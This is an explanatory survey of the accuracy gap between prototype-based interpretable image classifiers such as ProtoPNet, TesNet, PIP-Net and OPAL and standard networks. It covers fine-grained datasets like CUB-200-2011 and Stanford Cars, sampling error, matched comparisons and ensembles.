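# The accuracy gap between prototype networks and standard image classifiers

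## What prototype networks are and how the accuracy gap is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as 200 species of bird. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, but a standard neural network returns only a score for each class, without reasons. Prototype networks are image classifiers that give reasons by computing each class score from similarities between parts of the image and a set of learned prototypes. A prototype is a vector that stands for a typical image part, and the user sees it as a patch of a training image. The user can then read a decision as a set of comparisons, such as "the head of this bird looks like the head of that clay-colored sparrow." *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the approach in its present form with a network named ProtoPNet. The paper likens the network's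 reasoning to that of radiologists, who compare a suspected tumor with prototypical tumor images.

Building the comparison with prototypes into the network limits what it can compute, which may reduce its accuracy. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) still describes making interpretable models as accurate as black-box ones as an unresolved challenge. The size of the measured gap depends a good deal on which networks are compared and on which images.

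### One image through a standard classifier

The first and by far the largest component of a prototype network is the backbone, a convolutional network or vision transformer that is usually pretrained on a large dataset. The backbone turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a woodpecker, a typical convolutional backbone produces a 7 by 7 grid of 49 vectors, each of which describes one region of the photograph and some of its surroundings.

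The rest of the network is the head. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as global average pooling followed by a linear classifier. The pooling step averages the 49 vectors into a single vector z for the whole image. The linear classifier has a weight vector w and a constant b for each class, and the class's score is w·z + b. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these values over all classes. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

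Averaging and the linear layer are both linear, so one can split a class score from this head into 49 contributions and draw them as a heat map over the photograph. But the heat map shows only where the evidence lay, not which earlier case the region resembles, and the individual weights have no meaning that a bird expert could check.

### The same image through ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet keeps the backbone and changes the head. Chen and colleagues first add two small convolutional layers, which give each of the 49 feature vectors 128, 256 or 512 entries, depending on the version. The prototype layer follows and holds ten prototypes for each class, so 2,000 for the 200 bird species. Each prototype has the same length as one feature vector.

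For every prototype the network computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 feature vectors and converts it into a similarity:

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. With ε at 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, and squared distances of 0.01, 1 and 10 score 4.6, 0.7 and 0.1. The function is steep close to the prototype and almost flat far from it. Each prototype now has a 7 by 7 map of similarities, which the network can enlarge to the size of the photograph to show where the match is. The network passes on only the largest of the 49 values.

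The last layer computes a weighted sum of these maxima for each class, and softmax follows as before. In Chen and colleagues' worked example, the head of a test bird scores 6.499 against a head prototype of the red-bellied woodpecker. The weight for that prototype is 1.180, so the match contributes 7.669 points. The wing contributes another 4.950. The total for the red-bellied woodpecker is 32.736 points, against 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker, and the network correctly identifies the bird as red-bellied.

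The prototype head is more restricted than the standard head in several ways. Its last layer receives only similarity scores. It receives 2,000 of them, about as many as the 2,048 numbers a standard ResNet-50 passes to its linear layer, but each must express closeness to a single point in feature space, whereas a linear layer can keep raising a class's score as one feature grows and ignore the other features. Taking the maximum discards 48 of the 49 positions, so the score does not depend on how often a part occurs or how the parts are arranged. Each class has its own ten prototypes. Two extra terms in the training objective pull every training image toward a prototype of its own class and push its patches away from those of other classes, and a later training step drives the weights between a class and the prototypes of other classes toward zero. Another training step, projection, replaces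 each prototype with the nearest feature vector of a real training patch.

Later designs alter many of these details. According to Schlinge and colleagues, ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes and subtracts the average similarity from the maximum. PIP-Net has no explicit prototype vectors and uses the backbone's feature map directly as a set of similarity maps. In all of these designs, the class scores come from the presence of prototypes in the image.

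### The datasets

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from fine-grained datasets, whose classes are closely related kinds. These datasets are hard because their classes differ so little, as Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues noted when they introduced Stanford Dogs in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*. In principle, they also suit prototype networks rather well, since two species of bird may differ in one visible part. The table gives the usual splits. The counts for the five fine-grained datasets are those that Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) list for their experiments in *Keeping Parts Honest*.

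| Dataset | Classes | Number of classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | Bird species | 200 | 5,994 | 5,794 |
| Stanford Cars | Car makes, models and years | 196 | 8,144 | 8,041 |
| Stanford Dogs | Dog breeds | 120 | 12,000 | 8,580 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 25 dog and 12 cat breeds | 37 | 3,680 | 3,669 |
| Flowers-102 | Flowers common in the United Kingdom | 102 | 2,040 | 6,149 |
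| ImageNet-1K | Objects and animals of many kinds | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 (validation) |

Researchers report results on CUB-200-2011 (CUB) for nearly every prototype network. The dataset has only about 30 training images per species, so a network depends heavily on its backbone's pretraining, usually on ImageNet. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) warn on the page for their dataset, *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*, that its images overlap with ImageNet's. A pretrained backbone may therefore have already been trained on some of the CUB test images. This can inflate the accuracy of every network that starts from ImageNet weights, but it should have less effect on the difference between two networks that start from the same weights.

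ImageNet-1K covers a broader range of subjects than CUB, including dog breeds, vehicles, tools and furniture. It has five times as many classes and over two hundred times as many training images. Researchers usually report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images.

### Cropped and full images

Each CUB photograph comes with a bounding box, a rectangle that a person has drawn around the bird. Some researchers crop the photograph to this box before training and testing, and others use the full image. Cropping removes most of the background. It also shows the bird at a higher resolution, because the network resizes its input to a fixed number of pixels. However, cropping requires a person or a program to locate the bird first.

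The choice between cropped and full images can matter more than the design of the network. Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on both kinds of image with three backbones. Its accuracy was 78.0% on cropped images and 72.7% on full ones with VGG-19, 80.2% and 74.4% with DenseNet-121, and 80.1% and 75.7% with DenseNet-161. Cropping also helps some networks more than others, so one cannot correct a full-image result by adding a standard allowance. When Tomczyk and colleagues retrained six interpretable classifiers on crops made with an automatic foreground mask, the gains on CUB ranged from 0.7 to 5.4 points.

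Comparisons that mix cropped and uncropped images are fairly common. *ProtoMask* (2025), for instance, compares a new network on uncropped photographs with ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on bounding-box crops. The uncropped photographs were meant to make the new network's application realistic, which is a reasonable aim, but the resulting differences in accuracy combine the effects of architecture and cropping.

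### Two definitions of the gap

The phrase "accuracy gap" covers two quantities that answer different needs.

The matched gap is the accuracy of a standard classifier without a prototype layer (the baseline) minus the accuracy of a prototype network, in percentage points, when both networks share the same backbone, pretraining, data and image cropping. A positive value means that the prototype network is less accurate. In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues trained each baseline on the same augmented, cropped bird images as the corresponding ProtoPNet. The matched gap comes closest to isolating the effect of the prototype layer, but it does not control for how carefully researchers tuned each network, and a poorly tuned baseline makes the gap smaller.

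The gap to the best is the accuracy of the best unconstrained classifier known on a dataset minus that of the best prototype network. It measures how much accuracy someone would give up by insisting on a prototype network instead of using the most accurate classifier available. It reflects every difference between the two, including the size of the backbone, the data it was trained on and how many research groups have tried to set a record with each type of classifier.

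The two gaps can even have opposite signs, as an invented example shows. Suppose a group builds a prototype network that reaches 78% on an old backbone where the baseline reaches 76%. The matched gap is −2 points, in favor of the prototype network. On the same dataset, suppose the best standard classifier, which uses a much newer backbone, reaches 93%, and the best prototype network from any group reaches 88%. The gap to the best is then +5 points, in favor of the standard classifier. The group can truthfully report that prototypes did not reduce accuracy on its backbone, but a user who chose the best prototype network over the best standard classifier would still lose five points.

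Both gaps are differences in percentage points, so the same gap means a larger relative increase in errors when accuracy is already high. Losing three points increases errors by 15% if a network goes from 20 to 23 errors per hundred images, but by 75% if it goes from 4 to 7.

### Sampling error and one-point leads

A test set is a sample of the pictures that a network might meet, and another sample of the same size would give a slightly different accuracy. If a network classifies a proportion p of all such pictures correctly, and the test set holds n independent pictures, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

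√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error on CUB is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,794), or about 0.5 percentage points. On the 50,000 ImageNet images it is about 0.2 points. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, the smallest test set in the table, it is almost 0.7 points at 80% accuracy and under 0.4 at 95%. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side, so a reported 80% on CUB is compatible with a true accuracy between 79% and 81%.

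The accuracy gap is the difference between two such measurements, so it contains the error of both. If the two networks made their mistakes independently, the standard error of the gap on CUB would be √2 times 0.53, or about 0.74 points. A one-point lead, which is 58 of the 5,794 birds, would then be 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone often produces differences of that size.

In practice two networks tend to fail on the same difficult photographs, so the comparison is more precise than it would be if their mistakes were independent. The precision depends on how many images only one of the two gets right. If those images make up 10% of the CUB test set, with 5.5% for the leader and 4.5% for the other network, the standard error of the one-point difference falls to about 0.4 points and the lead becomes reasonably convincing. If they make up 20%, the standard error is about 0.6 points and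 the lead is doubtful again. A reader who has only the two accuracy figures can't calculate the overlap and should treat a one-point lead on CUB as unresolved. On ImageNet one point is 500 images, which is about four standard errors even under the pessimistic assumption of independent mistakes.

The "±" that often follows an accuracy figure usually measures variation between training runs, not sampling error. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it is the standard deviation over three runs, between 0.1 and 0.4 points on CUB. Tomczyk and colleagues report a spread of at most 0.5 points over three seeds for their own model, and single runs for its competitors. Every run uses the same test images, so the spread doesn't show how the result would change with new photographs, and averaging over more runs doesn't reduce the sampling error. A one-point lead on CUB is more convincing when it recurs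 on other datasets, which have different test images.

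## Single prototype networks against standard networks on fine-grained datasets

### ProtoPNet on birds and cars

Chen and colleagues reported the first accuracy gaps between ProtoPNet and matched standard classifiers. They built both models on each of six backbones and tested them on cropped CUB images. The table gives mean accuracies in percent over three runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Baseline | Matched gap |
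|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | −1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | −2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | 2.1 |

The baseline was more accurate than ProtoPNet with four of the six backbones. ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 points lower, and about 0.8 points lower on average across all six. The difference with DenseNet-121 is small enough that it could be sampling error, but the baseline's leads with the two ResNets and ProtoPNet's lead with VGG-19 are all around four standard errors or more, even if the two networks made their mistakes independently.

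The mean of 0.8 includes the VGG networks, where ProtoPNet was more accurate than the baseline. These are the oldest of the backbones and have the weakest baselines. ProtoPNet was less accurate with all four newer backbones, by 2.25 points on average. That figure is probably more useful than the overall mean, since few people who care about accuracy would choose a VGG network.

Single ProtoPNets trailed the best standard classifier, B-CNN, by a wider margin. Chen and colleagues list B-CNN's accuracy with bounding boxes as 85.1%, 4.9 points above their best single ProtoPNet, which also used them. On full images, B-CNN reached 84.1% and the best single ProtoPNet 75.7%, a gap of 8.4 points.

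Chen and colleagues report a loss of at most 3 points on Stanford Cars. Wang, Liu and colleagues later compared the same six backbones on both datasets in *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* and found a slightly larger loss on Cars. On cropped images, ProtoPNet's mean loss is 0.4 points on CUB and 2.3 on Cars, and it reaches 4.3 on Cars with ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. ProtoPNet is again more accurate than the standard network with both VGG backbones and less accurate with the other four, this time on both datasets. The split between older and newer backbones is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one group's training runs.

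Wang and colleagues also tested full CUB images, on which ProtoPNet's mean accuracy loss across the same six backbones is 2.8 points, compared with 0.4 on cropped images. Cropping may not explain the whole difference, because they used different data augmentation for the two kinds of image. But it is a plausible cause, because a full photograph contains more background for a prototype to match by mistake. Even on cropped images, they found prototypes for two albatross species that responded to the surface of the sea.

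### Single networks since ProtoPNet

Researchers have since changed almost every part of ProtoPNet's design. TesNet (2021) pushes each class's prototypes to be orthogonal, so that they represent different features. PIP-Net (2023) is trained to assign the same prototype to matching patches in two altered versions of an image. ST-ProtoPNet (2023), Wang and colleagues' own network, combines prototypes near the boundaries between classes with others far from them. ProtoPFormer (2022) and ProtoViT (2024) use vision transformers as backbones.

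Several designs depart further from the original. *InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) keeps the backbone frozen, rotates its feature space and treats each resulting channel as a prototype. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz and colleagues) compares the features of a frozen backbone with a learned list of prototypes. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes as orthogonal directions before training, then trains the backbone to align with them.

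The next table lists single-network accuracy in percent, with that of a baseline on the same backbone in parentheses. Results from before 2025 are marked as history because newer designs and backbones have overtaken most of them. A dash means the source comparison does not give that detail.

| Period | Year | Network | Backbone | Images | CUB (baseline) | Cars (baseline) | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
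| History | 2019 | ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | Cropped | 78.6 (82.2) | 88.8 (92.6) | Wang and colleagues |
| History | 2021 | TesNet | ResNet-34 | Cropped | 82.8 (82.2) | 90.9 (92.6) | Wang and colleagues |
| History | 2021 | TesNet | DenseNet-161 | Cropped | 84.6 (82.1) | 92.6 (92.5) | Wang and colleagues |
| History | 2022 | ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | Cropped | 80.3 (82.4) | 89.3 (92.6) | Struski and colleagues |
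| History | 2022 | ProtoPFormer | DeiT-Small | — | 84.9 (86.9) | 90.1 (89.9) | Janusz and colleagues |
| History | 2023 | PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | Cropped | 82.0 (83.2) | 86.5 (93.1) | Struski and colleagues |
| History | 2023 | PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Cropped | 84.3 (83.8) | 88.2 (91.0) | Struski and colleagues |
| History | 2023 | ST-ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | Cropped | 83.5 (82.2) | 91.4 (92.6) | Wang and colleagues |
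| History | 2023 | ST-ProtoPNet | DenseNet-161 | Cropped | 86.1 (82.1) | 92.7 (92.5) | Wang and colleagues |
| History | 2024 | InfoDisent | ResNet-34 | Cropped | 83.5 (82.4) | 92.8 (92.6) | Struski and colleagues |
| History | 2024 | ProtoViT | DeiT-Small | — | 85.4 (86.9) | 91.8 (89.9) | Janusz and colleagues |
| Recent | 2025 | LucidPPN | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB cropped | 81.5 (84.2) | 91.6 (87.8) | Carretero and colleagues |
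| Recent | 2026 | ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | — | 87.6 (88.4) | 92.6 (92.4) | Janusz and colleagues |
| Recent | 2026 | ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small | — | 86.9 (86.9) | 91.0 (89.9) | Janusz and colleagues |
| Recent | 2026 | OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB cropped, Cars full | 85.6 (84.2) | 90.3 (87.8) | Carretero and colleagues |

The ResNet-34 rows are the easiest to compare over time. On cropped CUB images, ProtoPNet trails its baseline by 3.6 points, while TesNet beats its baseline by 0.6 and ST-ProtoPNet by 1.3. So the accuracy gap on CUB had closed by 2021, at least with this backbone. On Cars with ResNet-34, TesNet and ST-ProtoPNet still trail the baseline by 1.7 and 1.2 points, but with DenseNet-161 they are level with it.

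ST-ProtoPNet is a borderline case of a single network because it has one backbone but sums the class scores of two prototype heads. A network with only the near-boundary prototypes reaches 83.0% on CUB with ResNet-34 and 85.2% with DenseNet-161. The second head therefore contributes less than one percentage point with these backbones and doesn't account for the lead over the baseline.

Other designs have a more mixed record. ProtoPool trails its baseline on both datasets with ResNet-34, and PIP-Net is 6.6 points behind on Cars with ResNet-50. The two older transformer designs trail on birds but lead on cars. In these rows, the prototype network's accuracy and the baseline's come from different groups, so the gaps are less reliable. For example, three groups' baselines for ConvNeXt-Tiny on CUB range from 83.8% to 88.4%, so PIP-Net's 84.3% could be half a point ahead or four points behind.

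The papers on the two 2026 networks include more systematic matched comparisons. Carretero and colleagues trained OPAL and a standard classifier under the same protocol on nine backbones and five datasets. OPAL was at least as accurate as the baseline in 39 of the 45 pairs, with a mean gain of 2.9 points and a largest loss of 1.0. The gain varied widely by dataset. Averaged over the nine backbones, it was 7.6 points on Cars and 4.5 on CUB, but only 1.1 on Oxford-IIIT Pet (Pets), 1.1 on Stanford Dogs (Dogs) and 0.4 on Flowers-102 (Flowers). The biggest gains occurred where the baselines were weak. For example, the ResNet-50 baseline reached only 71.9% on Cars, while other groups report 89% or more for the same backbone.

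Janusz and colleagues made twelve such comparisons for ProtoQuant, using three backbones and four datasets. ProtoQuant was less accurate than the standard network in seven, tied in two and more accurate in three. The differences ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 2.6, with a mean loss of about a quarter of a point. Their baselines are among the most accurate for these backbones, so this result may be better evidence that a prototype head can be added with little loss of accuracy than OPAL's larger gains over weaker baselines.

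### Nine networks on five datasets

Most of the older papers report only CUB and Cars, or CUB and Dogs. Carretero and colleagues assembled a wider comparison of OPAL and eight earlier prototype networks. They cropped the CUB and Dogs images to bounding boxes and left the images in the other datasets uncropped. In the table, the number in parentheses is the baseline's accuracy minus the prototype network's, so a negative number means the prototype network is more accurate.

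| Network | CUB | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (ConvNeXt-Tiny) | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 (5.0) | 86.1 (1.7) | 80.9 (10.1) | 77.4 (7.9) | 92.1 (3.5) |
| ProtoTree | 82.2 (2.0) | 86.6 (1.2) | 75.0 (16.0) | 58.9 (26.4) | 17.5 (78.1) |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7 (9.5) | 86.4 (1.4) | 81.2 (9.8) | 74.1 (11.2) | 90.3 (5.3) |
| TesNet | 84.6 (−0.4) | 92.6 (−4.8) | 88.7 (2.3) | 80.7 (4.6) | 83.4 (12.2) |
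| ProtoPool | 85.5 (−1.3) | 88.9 (−1.1) | 80.8 (10.2) | 71.7 (13.6) | 92.7 (2.9) |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 (−0.1) | 88.2 (−0.4) | 92.0 (−1.0) | 80.8 (4.5) | 91.8 (3.8) |
| MCPNet | 83.5 (0.7) | 83.2 (4.6) | 91.3 (−0.3) | 76.5 (8.8) | 94.7 (0.9) |
| LucidPPN | 81.5 (2.7) | 91.6 (−3.8) | 92.1 (−1.1) | 79.5 (5.8) | 95.0 (0.6) |
| OPAL | 85.6 (−1.4) | 90.3 (−2.5) | 92.8 (−1.8) | 86.9 (−1.6) | 96.1 (−0.5) |

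ProtoPNet trails the baseline by 5.0 points on CUB, 7.9 on Dogs and 10.1 on Pets. Of the eight earlier networks, three beat the baseline on CUB, four on Cars and three on Pets, but none beats it on Dogs or Flowers. The eight trail the baseline by a median of 1.4 points on CUB, 0.4 on Cars and 8.4 on Dogs.

ProtoTree, which sends an image down a decision tree with a prototype at each branching, falls to 17.5% accuracy on Flowers. That is well above the roughly 1% expected from guessing, so the tree learned something, but a loss of 78 points looks like failed training rather than an effect of comparing images with prototypes. Carretero and colleagues note that another group saw similarly low accuracy from ProtoTree on both Dogs and Flowers, so the failure seems to come from the method rather than one careless run. Medians are safer than means for this table because this entry would dominate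 any average for Flowers.

The numbers in parentheses compare prototype networks that use several different backbones with a single ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline, so the backbones are not matched. ProtoPNet's 79.2% on CUB equals the ResNet-34 result from 2019, when the ResNet-34 baseline was 82.3%. The gap with matched backbones was therefore 3.1 points, not 5.0. The mismatch can also overstate a prototype network's relative accuracy. TesNet's 84.6% on CUB and 92.6% on Cars equal the figures that Wang and colleagues give for DenseNet-161, whose baseline on Cars is 92.5%. Against that baseline, TesNet's lead on Cars shrinks from 4.8 points to 0.1.

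PIP-Net, MCPNet and LucidPPN allow a fairer comparison because their reported results use ConvNeXt-Tiny, the same backbone as the baseline. All three beat the baseline on Pets by 0.3 to 1.1 points, but trail it by 0.6 to 3.8 points on Flowers and by 4.5 to 8.8 on Dogs. Older backbones may therefore explain much of the older networks' large losses on Pets, but the losses on Dogs remain when the backbone is the same.

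### Three networks under one training setup

Schlinge and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed backbones by retraining ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with ResNet-50 throughout. They used cropped CUB and Cars images and added two datasets rarely used for prototype networks, NICO and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2). They took ten animal classes from NICO and split the images by color so that the test backgrounds differed from the training backgrounds. They took 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, from AwA2, and the network had to predict which ones applied to the animal in each image. The table shows mean accuracies in percent over four runs.

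| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 70.2 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| Cars | 82.6 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| NICO | 90.0 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| AwA2 | 43.9 | 46.3 | 62.4 |

This comparison includes no standard classifier, so it gives no matched accuracy gap, but it does test whether the networks rank in the same order on different datasets. PIP-Net ranks first on all four, although its lead over the next network shrinks to 1.4 points on NICO. ProtoPNet beats ProtoPool by almost 3 points on CUB but is slightly behind it on Cars. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that sharing prototypes between classes works better for cars because simple shapes and colors can describe a shared part such as a tire, while the features that bird species share are more complex.

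The AwA2 row exaggerates the differences between the three networks. Their F1 scores, which balance missed attributes against false ones, range from 91.7% to 94.5%. Accuracy is much lower, presumably because one wrong attribute makes the whole prediction count as wrong.

The comparison is perhaps most useful as a warning that retrained networks can fall short of their published accuracies. Schlinge and colleagues got accuracies on CUB and Cars roughly 5 to 10% below the original reports. For ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, they attribute the drop to shorter prototype vectors and the way they handled unequal class sizes. For PIP-Net, they attribute it to a coarser feature grid, 7 by 7 instead of 28 by 28, chosen to make the three networks comparable. Their split left about 6,200 CUB images for training, slightly more than the usual 5,994, so a lack of data does not explain the drop. They had expected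 some loss because they aimed to study interpretability under a common setup, not to reproduce the best accuracies. Still, they tuned the learning rates and schedules over 50 trials per dataset, which is more tuning than many groups do for a competitor's network.

### From birds and cars to other datasets

Among the eight earlier networks in Carretero and colleagues' comparison, there is little sign that a good result on birds (CUB) predicts a good result on pets or flowers. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the networks rank in the same order on two datasets and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation with CUB is 0.50 for Cars, 0.14 for Dogs, and practically zero for Pets and Flowers. ProtoPool is the clearest example, with the highest accuracy of the eight on CUB and the second lowest on both Dogs and Pets. Eight networks are too few for a precise estimate, and the mixed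 backbones add noise.

Some of this may be due to tuning. Carretero and colleagues took competitors' results from the original publications where they could, and otherwise obtained them from the official code. The designers had usually chosen their settings for birds and cars, and those settings may suit other datasets poorly. The results of Schlinge and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar training setup can lower accuracy by 5 to 10 points even on CUB and Cars. A drop of that size would account for many of the losses on Dogs and Pets.

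Matched comparisons give a better test, and Dogs has enough of them to be informative. The table below averages the matched gap over all backbones that the same group tested on both datasets. It leaves out Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 results because they pretrained that backbone on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, for full CUB images. ProtoPNet, TesNet and ST-ProtoPNet have ten prototypes per class here.

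| Network | Backbones | Images | Mean gap on CUB | Mean gap on Dogs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 6 | Full | 2.8 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| TesNet | 6 | Full | −2.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 6 | Full | −2.4 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| InfoDisent | 3 | Full | −1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| ProtoQuant | 3 | — | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| OPAL | 9 | Cropped | −4.5 | −1.1 | 3.4 |

Relative to their baselines, five of the six networks do 2.4 to 4.2 points worse on Dogs than on CUB. ProtoPNet's moderate loss on CUB becomes a large one on Dogs, where, with ten prototypes per class, it trails by 3.7 to 9.9 points on every backbone that Wang and colleagues tested. Poor retraining is an unlikely explanation, because the same paper reports a slightly smaller mean loss for ProtoPNet on cropped CUB than the original ProtoPNet paper did. TesNet, ST-ProtoPNet and InfoDisent go from a lead on CUB to a small loss on Dogs.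 OPAL stays ahead on Dogs, but its lead is only a quarter as large as on CUB.

Increasing the number of prototypes per class from ten to 90 reduces ProtoPNet's mean accuracy loss on Dogs from 7.0 to 4.3 points, and moves ST-ProtoPNet from 0.7 points behind the standard networks to 2.5 points ahead. It also gives the user nine times as many prototypes to inspect for each breed.

It is not settled why prototype networks compare less favorably with standard networks on dogs than on birds. One likely reason is that the images in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to tell these breeds apart, so the standard classifier is already strong and leaves a prototype network little room for improvement. ProtoPNet may also lose some of that ability when training rearranges the features around its prototypes. InfoDisent and ProtoQuant keep the backbone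 frozen and lose little accuracy, which is consistent with this. But OPAL retrains the whole backbone and loses no accuracy on average, so retraining can't be the full explanation.

There is less matched evidence for the remaining datasets. On Flowers, OPAL and ProtoQuant are each about 0.4 points ahead of their baselines on average, and on Pets OPAL is ahead by 1.1 points. The recent designs therefore avoid a large loss here, as they do on birds and cars, but the size of any lead varies by dataset. For the older designs, a good result on CUB is weak evidence about any other dataset, and it is reasonable to expect the gap on Dogs to be about three points less favorable than on birds.

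## How ensembles are used to claim parity

The best single ProtoPNet was 4.9 points less accurate than B-CNN on cropped bird images. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ProtoPNets can be "on par with some of the best-performing deep models". They base this claim on an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose outputs are added or averaged to give one prediction. The results for at least five later prototype networks also include ensembles.

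### Adding the scores of several networks

A network's logits are its class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. To combine three ProtoPNets, Chen and colleagues run an image through all three and add the logits for each class c:

S(c) = s₁(c) + s₂(c) + s₃(c)

The ensemble predicts the class with the highest total score. Suppose three networks score a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker. The first gets it wrong, giving the red-bellied woodpecker 30 points and the red-cockaded woodpecker 32. If the second gives them 33 and 25, and the third 31 and 28, the totals are 94 and 85 and the ensemble is right. A network with a large gap between its scores can outweigh one with a small gap.

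Chen and colleagues argue that adding the logits of several ProtoPNets gives a model as readable as each network alone. They describe each ProtoPNet as a "scoring sheet" that lists similarities, weights and points for every class. Since each logit is already a sum of weighted similarities, adding three logits only makes the sheet longer. The combined model is equivalent to one network with a single last layer over 6,000 similarity scores instead of 2,000. The TesNet paper, *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (2021), makes the same argument and concludes that there is "no loss of interpretability".

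The algebra is correct, but it also applies to standard classifiers. A standard head computes w·z + b, so the sum of three standard logits is also a linear score of the three concatenated feature vectors. Anyone can combine standard classifiers in the same way, with the same amount of computation.

### Why averaging helps any classifier

Each network's score for a class contains some error. Suppose the errors of K networks all have variance σ², and each pair of networks has error correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then

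σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With a correlation of 0.5, three networks reduce the variance to 67% of its original value and five reduce it to 60%, but no number of networks can reduce it below 50%. The first few networks therefore bring most of the benefit, and errors that all of them share never average out. (Adding the scores instead of averaging them makes no difference to which class comes first.)

The three ProtoPNets that Chen and colleagues combined on full CUB images have accuracies of 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%. If their mistakes were independent, at least two of the three would be right on 83.6% of the images, so even a simple majority vote would beat the best network by about eight points. If they always failed on the same images, the vote would add almost nothing. The real ensemble reaches 80.8%, which is consistent with mistakes that only partly overlap.

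This argument does not depend on prototypes, and the evidence suggests that separate training matters more than the number of prototypes. Wang and colleagues put two prototype heads of the same type on one backbone and added their logits. On cropped CUB images, this raised accuracy by only 0 to 0.6 points over a network with one such head. They also gave single ProtoPNets 40 prototypes per class instead of ten. The best one pretrained on ImageNet reached 78.5% on full images with 8,000 prototypes, 2.3 points below Chen and colleagues' ensemble, which has 6,000 in total.

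In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) found a similar limit for ProtoPool. Its accuracy stops rising at around 200 shared prototypes, but combining three networks of that size still adds about two points on CUB.

### ProtoPNet's three ensembles

On full CUB images, the ensemble of ProtoPNets with VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 backbones reaches 80.8% accuracy, 5.1 points more than its best member. It still does not reach parity with B-CNN (84.1%) or with MA-CNN (86.5%), a network that learns to attend to several parts of the bird.

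The cropped ensemble combines three ProtoPNets, built on VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. It reaches 84.8% accuracy, against 85.1% for B-CNN with bounding boxes. The 0.3-point difference is about 17 of the 5,794 test birds, well within sampling error. This comparison best supports the claim of parity.

On Stanford Cars, an ensemble with the same three backbones reaches 91.4% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for B-CNN and 92.5% and 92.8% for the attention-based networks RA-CNN and MA-CNN. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some gap to the best models remains and suggest that more extensive training might reduce it.

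### Ensembles of later prototype networks

In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) average the class probabilities of three or five ProtoTrees. On CUB, a single tree has a mean accuracy of 82.2%, three trees reach 86.6% and five reach 87.2%. On Cars, the figures are 86.6%, 90.3% and 91.5%. All the trees for a dataset use the same pretrained ResNet-50, so the gain of several points doesn't come from mixing backbone designs.

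The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of ensembles with that of the best single network of the same type. For ProtoTree, the single-network figure is the mean over five trees. Deformable ProtoPNet divides each prototype into smaller pieces that can shift position. The ProtoPNet results on Dogs, the Deformable ProtoPNet results on Dogs and CUB, and the single ProtoPNet result on Cars come from Wang and colleagues.

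| Dataset and images | Network | Prototypes in one network | Single | Three together | Five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, cropped | ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 80.2 | 84.8 | — |
| CUB, cropped | TesNet | 2,000 | 84.8 | 86.2 | — |
| CUB, cropped | ProtoPool | 202 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| CUB, cropped | ST-ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| CUB, full | ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 75.7 | 80.8 | — |
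| CUB, full | TesNet | 2,000 | 80.2 | 83.5 | — |
| CUB, full | ProtoTree | 202 | 82.2 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| CUB, full | Deformable ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 86.4 | — | 87.8 |
| CUB, full | ST-ProtoPNet | 8,000 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Cars | ProtoPNet | 1,960 | 89.5 | 91.4 | — |
| Cars, full | TesNet | 1,960 | 90.0 | 93.1 | — |
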